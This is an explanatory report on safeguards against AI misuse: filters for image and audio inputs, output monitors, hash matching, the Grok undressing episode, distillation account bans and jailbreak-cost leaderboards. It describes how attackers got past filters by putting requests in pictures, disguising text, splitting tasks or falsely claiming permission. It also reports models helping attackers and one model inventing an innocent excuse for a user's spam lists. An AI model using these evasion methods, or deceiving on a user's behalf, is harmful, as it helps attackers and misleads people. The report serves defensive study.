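The width of the margin also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5, another model from 2026, is much worse at hacking than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it cybersecurity safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 users see fewer false positives because an attacker who got past its filters would gain less.

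## Filtering pictures in generative AI

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by rewording their request. A user can also put a request in a picture or sound recording instead of text, because many AI models now accept both. Spammers used a similar method around 2005, when they sent their advertisements as pictures of text. Unlike mail providers, AI companies also have to deal with forbidden pictures that their own models can produce, as well as those the models receive.

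### Requests inside pictures

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, tested three filters on 100 plainly worded harmful requests. They sent each request once as text and once as a picture of the same words, without disguising anything.

| Filter | Can it read pictures? | Blocked as text | Blocked as a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | No | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 81 | 0 |
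| GuardReasoner-VL | Yes | 99 | 99 |

The first two filters also let every harmless picture through, because the pictures never reached them. Spammers had to distort their pictures to get past the character recognition that Biggio and colleagues tested, but here an undistorted picture was enough.

How much a filter matters depends on the model behind it. With no filter, one model in the study refused most of the requests and gave harmful answers to only 6% of the pictures, while Pixtral gave harmful answers to 60%. The two text-only filters left Pixtral's rate at 59% and 61%, while the filter that could read pictures cut it to 2%.

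Counting total refusals can hide a filter's failures. With a third model, the system refused 91 of the 100 pictures when it used a text-only filter and all 100 when it used GuardReasoner-VL. The text-only filter blocked none of the 91; the model itself refused them all. A company that looked only at the total might think its filter was fine until it switched to a model that refused less often.

All three were small models that anyone can download, so these figures don't measure how often the trick works on a large commercial service.

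### Filters for pictures, video and sound

A company can extract the words from a picture and pass them to its text filter, as mail providers did in 2006. This misses pictures in which the harmful part isn't written down, such as a photograph that changes the meaning of an innocent question. Similarly, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transcript of speech loses the speaker's tone and any background sounds. Checking a video one frame at a time can miss a danger that depends on the order of events, such as a demonstration of how to assemble a device.

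Zhu and colleagues instead trained one classifier on 181,000 examples of text, pictures, video and sound. It writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. They compared it with other filters using the F1 score, which penalises both kinds of error:

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *m* + *a*)

Here *c* is the number of harmful items the filter catches, *m* is the number it misses, and *a* is the number of false alarms. A filter that catches 80 of 100 harmful items and raises 40 false alarms scores 160/220, or 73%.

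| Average F1 on harmful requests | Text | Pictures | Video | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.8% | 38.8% | 52.7% | Not supported |
| Qwen3-Omni, a general model | 76.9% | 47.4% | 45.4% | 83.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 80.0% | 76.1% | 69.0% | Not supported |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 82.0% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 86.0% |

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3-Omni can both process pictures, but they were poor at judging which ones to block, even though Qwen3-Omni is about four times the size of GuardReasoner-Omni. A filter evidently also needs training in what to block.

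The 92.4% probably overstates performance, because four of the five collections of test pictures also supplied training examples. The average for sound also obscures a weakness, since GuardReasoner-Omni scored almost 100% on two sound collections but only 45% on the hardest one, even though it had trained on examples from that collection.

### The model has to understand the picture too

Image spam worked because people could read pictures that software couldn't. In a jailbreak, the AI model has to read the picture, so the attack fails if a user distorts it too much for the model to make out.

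The developer also controls the model that reads the picture, and can use that model or a similar one to check what request the picture contains. It can also check the answer, which is ordinary text whether the user typed, photographed or recorded the question. Mail providers in 2006 had no comparable way to use the recipient's ability to read images.

But this advantage disappears if the filter is much weaker than the model. Companies have a reason to use weaker filters, since running a second copy of a large model on every request could roughly double the computing cost.

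In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests in text, in ways that the models could often decode. WildGuard blocked only 28–30% of the disguised requests, the models refused another 34–44% of the total, and 25–48% of the attacks succeeded. When given the original requests, WildGuard blocked 98%. It could recognise the requests as harmful but couldn't decode the disguised versions, whereas the models sometimes could.

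Some published tests give the filter the attacker's undisguised request, which it would never receive in real use. This makes defences look better than they are. One defence appeared to cut successful attacks by 63 percentage points, but when the researchers corrected the test, the reduction fell to 3 points and was not statistically significant.

The shift from text to pictures that occurred in spam recurs in generative AI mainly where a company puts a text-only filter in front of a model that accepts images. This is easier to fix than it was in 2006 because filters that can analyze pictures already exist.

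### Screening prompts and finished pictures

Image generators need checks on what they produce as well. Suppose a user uploads a photograph to ChatGPT and asks it to change the person's clothes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, both from 2026, describe three checks:

1. Classifiers examine the request before it goes to the image generator, and the system refuses it if it breaks the rules.
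2. A monitor examines all the text and pictures that the generator is about to use, and can stop it from starting.
3. The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

The monitor is a model that can read both text and pictures, and OpenAI trained it to reason about what the user intends. OpenAI's 2025 image generator already had checks before and after generation, but according to OpenAI (2025), text and image classifiers checked the prompts.

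The third check is valuable because it doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request. Disguised wording may fool the first two checks, but the finished picture normally has to show the forbidden thing openly, or the user wouldn't want it. The system can also wait for the whole picture, whereas a text classifier often has to judge an answer while it is still being written. However, by then the company has already paid for the computing, so stopping a bad request earlier is cheaper.

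A finished picture also may not show whether the person in it is real or agreed to the picture. To judge that, a filter needs the original photograph and the request, and even those may not show whether the person consented.

Video needs more checks than still pictures. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, for a video generator released in 2025, lists material that its safety models examine, including prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. The descriptions might catch some of what separate frames and transcripts miss.

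### Fingerprints of known illegal images

Companies can recognise known images of child sexual abuse without storing copies of them. Child protection organisations keep lists of fingerprints, which are short codes computed from previously identified images. A company computes the fingerprint of each uploaded picture and checks it against these lists.

The signatures that mail providers used against image spam changed if a single pixel changed. Fingerprints for illegal images are designed to stay almost the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture. A simple method works like this:

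1. Shrink the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
2. For each square except the last in a row, write 1 if it is brighter than its right-hand neighbour and 0 if it isn't. This gives 8 × 8 = 64 digits.
3. Count the digits that differ from each fingerprint on the list, and report a match if there are, say, five or fewer.

Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32 digits on average. Raising the limit of five catches more altered copies but also causes more false matches. Deployed systems are more sophisticated but follow the same principle.

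Matching can keep known images out of a model's training data and stop users from uploading them. It can't recognise a new image, because nobody has put its fingerprint on a list, and an image generator makes a new image every time. Once somebody has found and listed a generated image, matching can help stop it from spreading. Before that, a company has to rely on classifiers that judge what the picture shows. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate document about its classifier for child sexual abuse images.

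### The Grok images of January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X. It had a public account on X, and users could reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to alter it. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

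Several groups tried to count the sexualised pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample, and some of the others effectively did too, but the groups used different definitions and dates.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December – 1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
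| Genevieve Oh, a researcher | 24 hours in early January | Images posted that day | About 6,700 an hour sexually suggestive or undressed |
| The New York Times | 31 December – 8 January | 525,000 | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | 20,000 | 65% sexualised, or about 3 million |

The first row comes from Bouchaud (2026), *Grok Unleashed*, and the second from Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Oh's figure would come to about 160,000 images a day, while the newspaper's estimate works out at 200,000 and CCDH's at over 270,000. CCDH also counted men and children, and it included anyone in swimwear or underwear.

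CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample. It scaled this up to the 4.6 million images it believed Grok had made, and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 examples, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages would add to the uncertainty.

Users didn't need a jailbreak to get past Grok's input filtering. Some requests, including ones for extremist propaganda, were worded explicitly, and Bouchaud concluded from this that the filtering was insufficient.

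The pictures weren't hard to detect either. The New York Times used two existing AI models, one to find women and the other to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used a small version of Google's Gemini. xAI could have run similar checks before Grok posted anything.

False alarms would have been less of a problem than they are for weapons classifiers, because so much of the traffic was bad. If 65% of the images were sexualised, and a filter caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about 97% of the images it blocked would have been sexualised. It would still have blocked some pictures of people who had agreed to them, but X also knew who had posted each photograph and who was asking to change it. In Bouchaud's sample of replies that mentioned Grok, 97.5% came from someone other than the original poster.

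### Limits on Grok

On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. The restriction put a price on making images, much as postage would have done for sending spam, but anyone willing to pay could still make the same pictures.

About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available.

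*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. X's three annual risk reports to the EU didn't mention Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The main failure was therefore that xAI and X screened too little, since the technology was readily available.

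### What regulators did

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations in January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation on 12 January (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the most serious cases, ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw their services. By mid-October, Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content but had not issued even a provisional finding. The European Commission's investigation was also still undecided in early December, almost a year after the images appeared.

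Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026), companies can't offer such systems in the EU without adequate safeguards, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) says the safeguards must reliably prevent these images, allow for foreseeable misuse, and correct misuse that the company observes or others report. A company that blocks one kind of request and ignores reports of the next could therefore break the law.

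Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it hadn't yet enforced the existing one against X. The first days of the ban gave this view some support. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people with AI were still accessible in the EU. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reported that the Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms. Like the banks that served spammers, these companies are fewer and harder to replace than the sites and apps that depend on them.

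## Account bans and identity checks at AI companies

A classifier often can't tell from a dual-use request alone whether the user's purpose is legitimate. Anthropic writes that the legitimacy of a task such as breaking into a company's network depends on who does it and under what authorisation. AI companies therefore also judge accounts by their past conduct, as mail providers do with senders.

### Finding and banning networks of accounts

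Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that looks harmless on its own. It asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. But variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, which suggested that somebody was collecting the answers to train another model.

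Anthropic identifies related accounts by comparing details that no single conversation reveals, such as IP addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. It also shares technical indicators of these attacks with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, much as the first spam blacklist operators shared addresses. Some of these partners had seen the same people on their own platforms.

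In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. The accounts had over 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Technical data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Technical data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
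| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Servers, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

Anthropic describes this evidence but does not publish the records. The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest user could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have had to be very strict to stop the copying. Some accounts were used much more heavily, however. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged thousands of exchanges each.

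OpenAI bans accounts on a similar scale. The company says it removes whole networks at once, amounting to thousands or even tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is faster than finding each account separately, but a mistaken link between two accounts could get an innocent user banned. The number of bans is also a poor measure of how well they work, because the operators can open new accounts.

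OpenAI has therefore also tried to make the accounts less useful. Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer, and OpenAI shows users only a summary. In the company's own experiment, a model that learned from the full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than one that learned from summaries and answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, since early July 2026, had been manipulating its models into reproducing the hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to Moonshot, though Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence.

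In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract the model's reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If real attackers do as badly against GPT-6.2 Astra, its resistance to extraction should hinder distillers, who train their own models on another model's outputs, more than bans do. A banned distiller needs another account, but even with one they would rarely get the reasoning. They could still collect ordinary answers, which are also useful for training.

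Companies also ban accounts for other kinds of misuse. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports on a propaganda operation whose members used VPNs, which hide a user's real IP address. Google uses what it learns from misuse of its Gemini models to improve its classifiers and the models, so an investigation can be useful even if the attacker comes back under another name.

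### Resellers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The three laboratories got it through proxy services, which resell access to American models. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. This made the copying harder to spot, just as spam was harder to block when it came from a server that also carried legitimate mail. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the reseller replaced it.

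Resellers most often got their accounts through Anthropic's programmes for education, security research and start-ups. The company has since tightened its checks on all three, which also affects honest students and small companies.

The laboratories could also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

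### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 lawsuit

A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used other people's accounts. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that the group searched public sources for login details customers had accidentally exposed. These included API keys, the secret codes a customer's software sends to identify itself to an AI service.

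Some members wrote tools for using the stolen keys and getting around the safeguards. Others adapted the tools and sold access, often at several price levels. The buyers mostly made sexual images, many of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) puts the output at thousands of harmful images. A request sent with a stolen key appears to come from the key's owner, so it benefits from the owner's good record, like spam from a hijacked mailbox. If the company bans the account, it cuts off the customer whose key was stolen.

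Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website that the group relied on. Members began to blame each other, and several suspected members e-mailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. Two months later Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft considers the quarrelling a sign that lawsuits deter such groups. It gave no figures for misuse before and after the seizure, so the effect on misuse is unknown.

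Microsoft had already used the same method against spammers' suppliers. Its *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* describes a 2020 action against Necurs, a botnet of more than nine million computers whose operators sent spam and rented out infected machines. Microsoft worked out which domain names the botnet would use next and blocked over six million of them. FireEye had tried this against the Srizbi botnet in 2008 and run out of money, but Microsoft had a court order and partners in 35 countries. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York made the order permanent through a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendants don't respond.

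The best evidence that suing suppliers works comes from the case against Storm-1152, a Vietnamese group that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to spammers and other criminals. It also sold tools for getting past captchas. Fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after Microsoft seized the group's websites and servers, though Microsoft does not say how long the drop lasted.

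These lawsuits could work even if no defendant came to court, because the groups depended on American companies that had to obey the judge. Storm-2139's websites, for example, had .org and .net addresses, which two companies in Reston, Virginia, manage. AI companies also have an advantage that mail providers lacked. Spammers recovered their botnets after the McColo shutdown because the computers were still infected, but a stolen API key stops working once someone notices the theft and the owner cancels the key.

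### What attackers told the models

In August 2026, Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of records that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. The records included prompts to coding tools such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* found no sophisticated jailbreaks in these prompts. Most of the time, the attackers wrote that they had permission to do what they were asking for, and the model helped.

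Many attackers claimed to own the computers they were attacking. Others described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. Some split a job into pieces, as in the jailbreaks that led Anthropic to redesign its classifiers. One group gave each piece to a different AI agent and described it in neutral words. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected.

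One user was building a system for sending bulk e-mail. He had lists of tens of millions of addresses and wanted to find out which ones still worked by sending each a "privacy policy update" from a social network called Tubely. The model pointed out that the people on one list had never signed up for Tubely, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user answered that about 50 million people had once been on Tubely, and the model withdrew its objection. It also invented an innocent explanation for the other companies' names on some of the lists.

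The user had less success with Gmail. His messages failed every DKIM check because he had not set up the signatures correctly, and Gmail began to limit how many it accepted. He could have fixed the signatures, as other spammers had, but he could not have passed the check by making up an explanation.

Some models asked for proof of permission. One requested a link to the bug bounty programme or a written agreement before it would test a company's systems. But the models were inconsistent. In one set of conversations, a model required written permission before it would run an exploit against a website, but at other times accepted "it's my own site" and helped to guess passwords. Another model built attack software for a man who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, and began to resist only after he had the basic tools.

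These records come from people who carelessly exposed them, so attackers who use better jailbreaks may be underrepresented. Talos also doesn't report how often a claim of permission worked. Still, the cases show that a classifier designed to resist elaborate jailbreaks can leave a much simpler weakness if the model accepts users' claims about themselves without checking them.

A claim of permission is poor evidence because an attacker can make it as easily as anyone else. Suppose ten defenders ask for exploit code for every attacker who does, and 90% of each group say they have permission. Among the people who say so, there are still ten defenders for every attacker. Now suppose that an identity check passes 90% of the defenders but only 5% of the attackers. Among those who pass, the ratio is

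10 × 0.90 / 0.05 = 180 to 1

These percentages are invented, and a real check may do worse. The check still helps because an attacker can't pass it just by typing a sentence. E-mail authentication is better than trusting the "From" line for the same reason.

### Access for vetted users

AI companies have set up programmes that check users' identities and then relax some safeguards for them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May 2026. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with the normal safeguards. Approved defenders could use it with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for tasks including breaking into systems with the owner's permission.

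OpenAI illustrates the levels of access with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. When a user asked for code that exploits the flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and could offer a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. The version for approved defenders wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do that and tried it on a test system.

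Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Overview* explains that the company may ask applicants to verify their identity, describe their security work and say which workspace they will use. OpenAI also considers the risks and the applicant's ability to help cybersecurity more broadly. Paying for a contract does not guarantee approval. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They can't resell their access or use it to serve their own customers, which rules out the kind of business that supplied the distillers. OpenAI still blocks approved defenders' requests for help with stealing passwords or deploying malware.

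By November 2026 the programme was part of OpenAI's Daybreak and had two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for simulated attacks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that OpenAI was offering a new model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few Red customers first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Google's Fairwind programme both give vetted users a model without its cybersecurity safeguards; Fairwind's is Gemini 4 Argon.

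### Objections to identity checks

Members of these programmes give up some privacy. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means an AI company does not keep their prompts and answers. OpenAI does not include this in Trusted Access by default, and Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may restrict its most permissive models for customers who have it. This is awkward for a consultant who has promised to keep a client's code secret. OpenAI's reason is that it can't see how such customers are using the model. An identity check shows only who applied, so the company needs some record of what they do afterwards. This is a good reason to monitor people who write exploits, but a weaker one for monitoring those who joined only because the ordinary model kept blocking harmless work.

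Vetting can also exclude small organisations and foreigners. A hospital with one computer technician may need the help more than a large security company does, but will find it harder to show that it can strengthen cybersecurity in general. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in credits to defenders who can't afford Daybreak (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*), and is admitting more individual researchers to the Blue level. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes its work with foreign institutions. But credits don't help applicants whom OpenAI rejects, and a partnership with NATO doesn't help researchers in countries outside the alliance.

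Excluded users also lose more than they used to. In May, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5 and not much more capable, but GPT-6 Cyber outperforms the general GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have only a limited time to prepare before advanced hacking tools become widely available. If so, OpenAI has a reason to admit defenders quickly, but doing so makes it hard to check each one carefully.

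Criminals may steal an approved user's account instead of applying for their own. An account with access to GPT-6 Cyber would be very valuable, because researchers using the model developed working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux's core software, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI requires individuals with access to its most permissive models to use a login method that resists phishing, and organisations can use their own equivalent. This protects against fake login pages, but would not by itself protect an API key left in public, as Storm-2139's victims did with theirs. Reserving a workspace for internal security work should help, because a thief who uses it to attack other companies is more likely to stand out.

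First-time offenders are the hardest to stop, because reputation systems can't recognise people who have done nothing wrong yet. Vetted access makes misuse harder for them by requiring evidence that they can be trusted, as Wong thought mail providers should require of unknown domains. But a real security professional who decides to commit a crime could still pass. OpenAI would know that person's name, which might deter anyone who expects the crime to be traced. Knowing the name would not help if the first attack did serious damage before anyone reviewed the account.

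## Measuring what it costs to jailbreak a model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests by a government body that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Testing only whether safeguards can be broken therefore doesn't distinguish careful companies from careless ones, so researchers have begun to measure how much time or money it takes to break them.

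### Hours of expert work

The institute compared two models released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to get past the earlier model's biological safeguards, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the later model's safeguards took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new jailbreak.

Other safeguards were much weaker. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute found that the strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much work the company had put into them. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

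In spring 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in its test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* relays OpenAI's account that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing of the next model, some within hours, and that OpenAI blocked those particular attacks before release.

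All these times come from specialists, and the institute expects a novice would take far longer. A different specialist might need half as long or twice as long, so hours are a poor basis for ranking companies.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, ran the same prepared attacks on models from four companies in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the group collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500 combinations.

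The test had 72 harmful requests in each of five domains. Trying every attack on every request would have taken more than two million conversations, so the researchers worked in stages:

1. They tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept it for that domain if it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests and again kept those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them, or 54.

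An AI model graded the answers. An attack counted as successful only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
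| Average cost per jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Estimated cost of the first: chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cybersecurity | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

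The first two rows count attacks that were universal in at least one domain. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks met that standard, so an attacker with the same judgement would usually succeed on the first or second try.

The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. They assumed the attacker would try each combination on 8 requests, test the promising ones on about 100, and stop at the first that passed. They also adjusted for near-copies, because ten variations on one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

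The estimated cost depends heavily on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity. By the other method, the first jailbreak in that domain would cost $206, more than in any other domain where Grok failed. Both methods count only the fees for using the model, not the attacker's time or the cost of building tools like FAR.AI's and replacing any accounts the model's developer closes.

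The announcement also states that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. The full results contradict this, since no attack was universal in biology on any of the four models. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes on a podcast interview, Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, offers some reasons why biology was different. Companies started with biology and focused their voluntary commitments on it. Harmful requests are also easier to identify in biology than in chemistry, where much of the knowledge needed to make weapons has ordinary industrial uses.

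### What "over $14,200" means

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 possible attacks would work on a model. The chance that 1,000 random attacks would all fail is then

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If none of the 1,000 works, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 would work. They use this limit to calculate how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak, if one exists.

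The lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak is $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok 4.5 in biology. This figure reflects how much searching FAR.AI did, so it doesn't show which of these safeguards is strongest or how much more a jailbreak would cost.

It also applies only to this kind of search. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's answers, because running them at that scale would have been too expensive. Franco (2026), of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used them. The strongest one got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 6.1% of the requests and from Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5%, usually after one or two revisions. Both rates are far below the 75% that FAR.AI required for a universal jailbreak, but they show that a model with a score of zero on the leaderboard can still give harmful answers.

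GPT-5.5 allows a more direct comparison. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain, but the UK institute had developed one for cybersecurity in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. The testing methods also differed, since the institute's experts could invent new attacks while FAR.AI's software could only recombine old ones.

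Timm and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their grader missed 24% of the successful answers in a sample that people checked, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher. They tested only conversations, not models working as agents, and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

### Later rankings

In August, the security company F5 published a separate ranking in *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026), which also put Claude Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

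The models in both rankings now have successors. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, last updated its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 2 December 2026. The tracker covers 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse and measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
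| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 34 attempts on average to get one forbidden biological answer from GPT-6.2 Astra, and 16 from Gemini 4 Neon. A single answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, but they suggest that Google's safeguards are still weaker than OpenAI's.

### The jailbreak tax

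Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. Researchers call this loss of quality the jailbreak tax. If a model without safeguards answers a fraction *B* of questions correctly, and a jailbroken one answers a fraction *J*, then

tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*

For example, a fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%.

Checking whether bomb instructions are correct is difficult and dangerous. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore made models refuse harmless questions in subjects such as mathematics, where the right answers are known. They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals. Some barely reduced accuracy, but the worst cut it by 92%.

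Those tests used models that are now old. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using questions about biology and other sciences. The average tax was 33.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest. The tax is lower on stronger models partly because they can more easily follow the complicated instructions in many jailbreaks.

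Even with a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 did better on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without one. On four of the five sets of questions, the jailbroken model came within a few percentage points of Claude Opus 4.5, the previous version. An attacker who used an average jailbreak therefore lost about as much performance as they would have by using the previous version.

The most effective jailbreak reduced accuracy even less, by only 2% for Opus 4.6. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past Anthropic's classifiers 92–100% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise companies not to count on this loss of accuracy when they argue that a model is safe.

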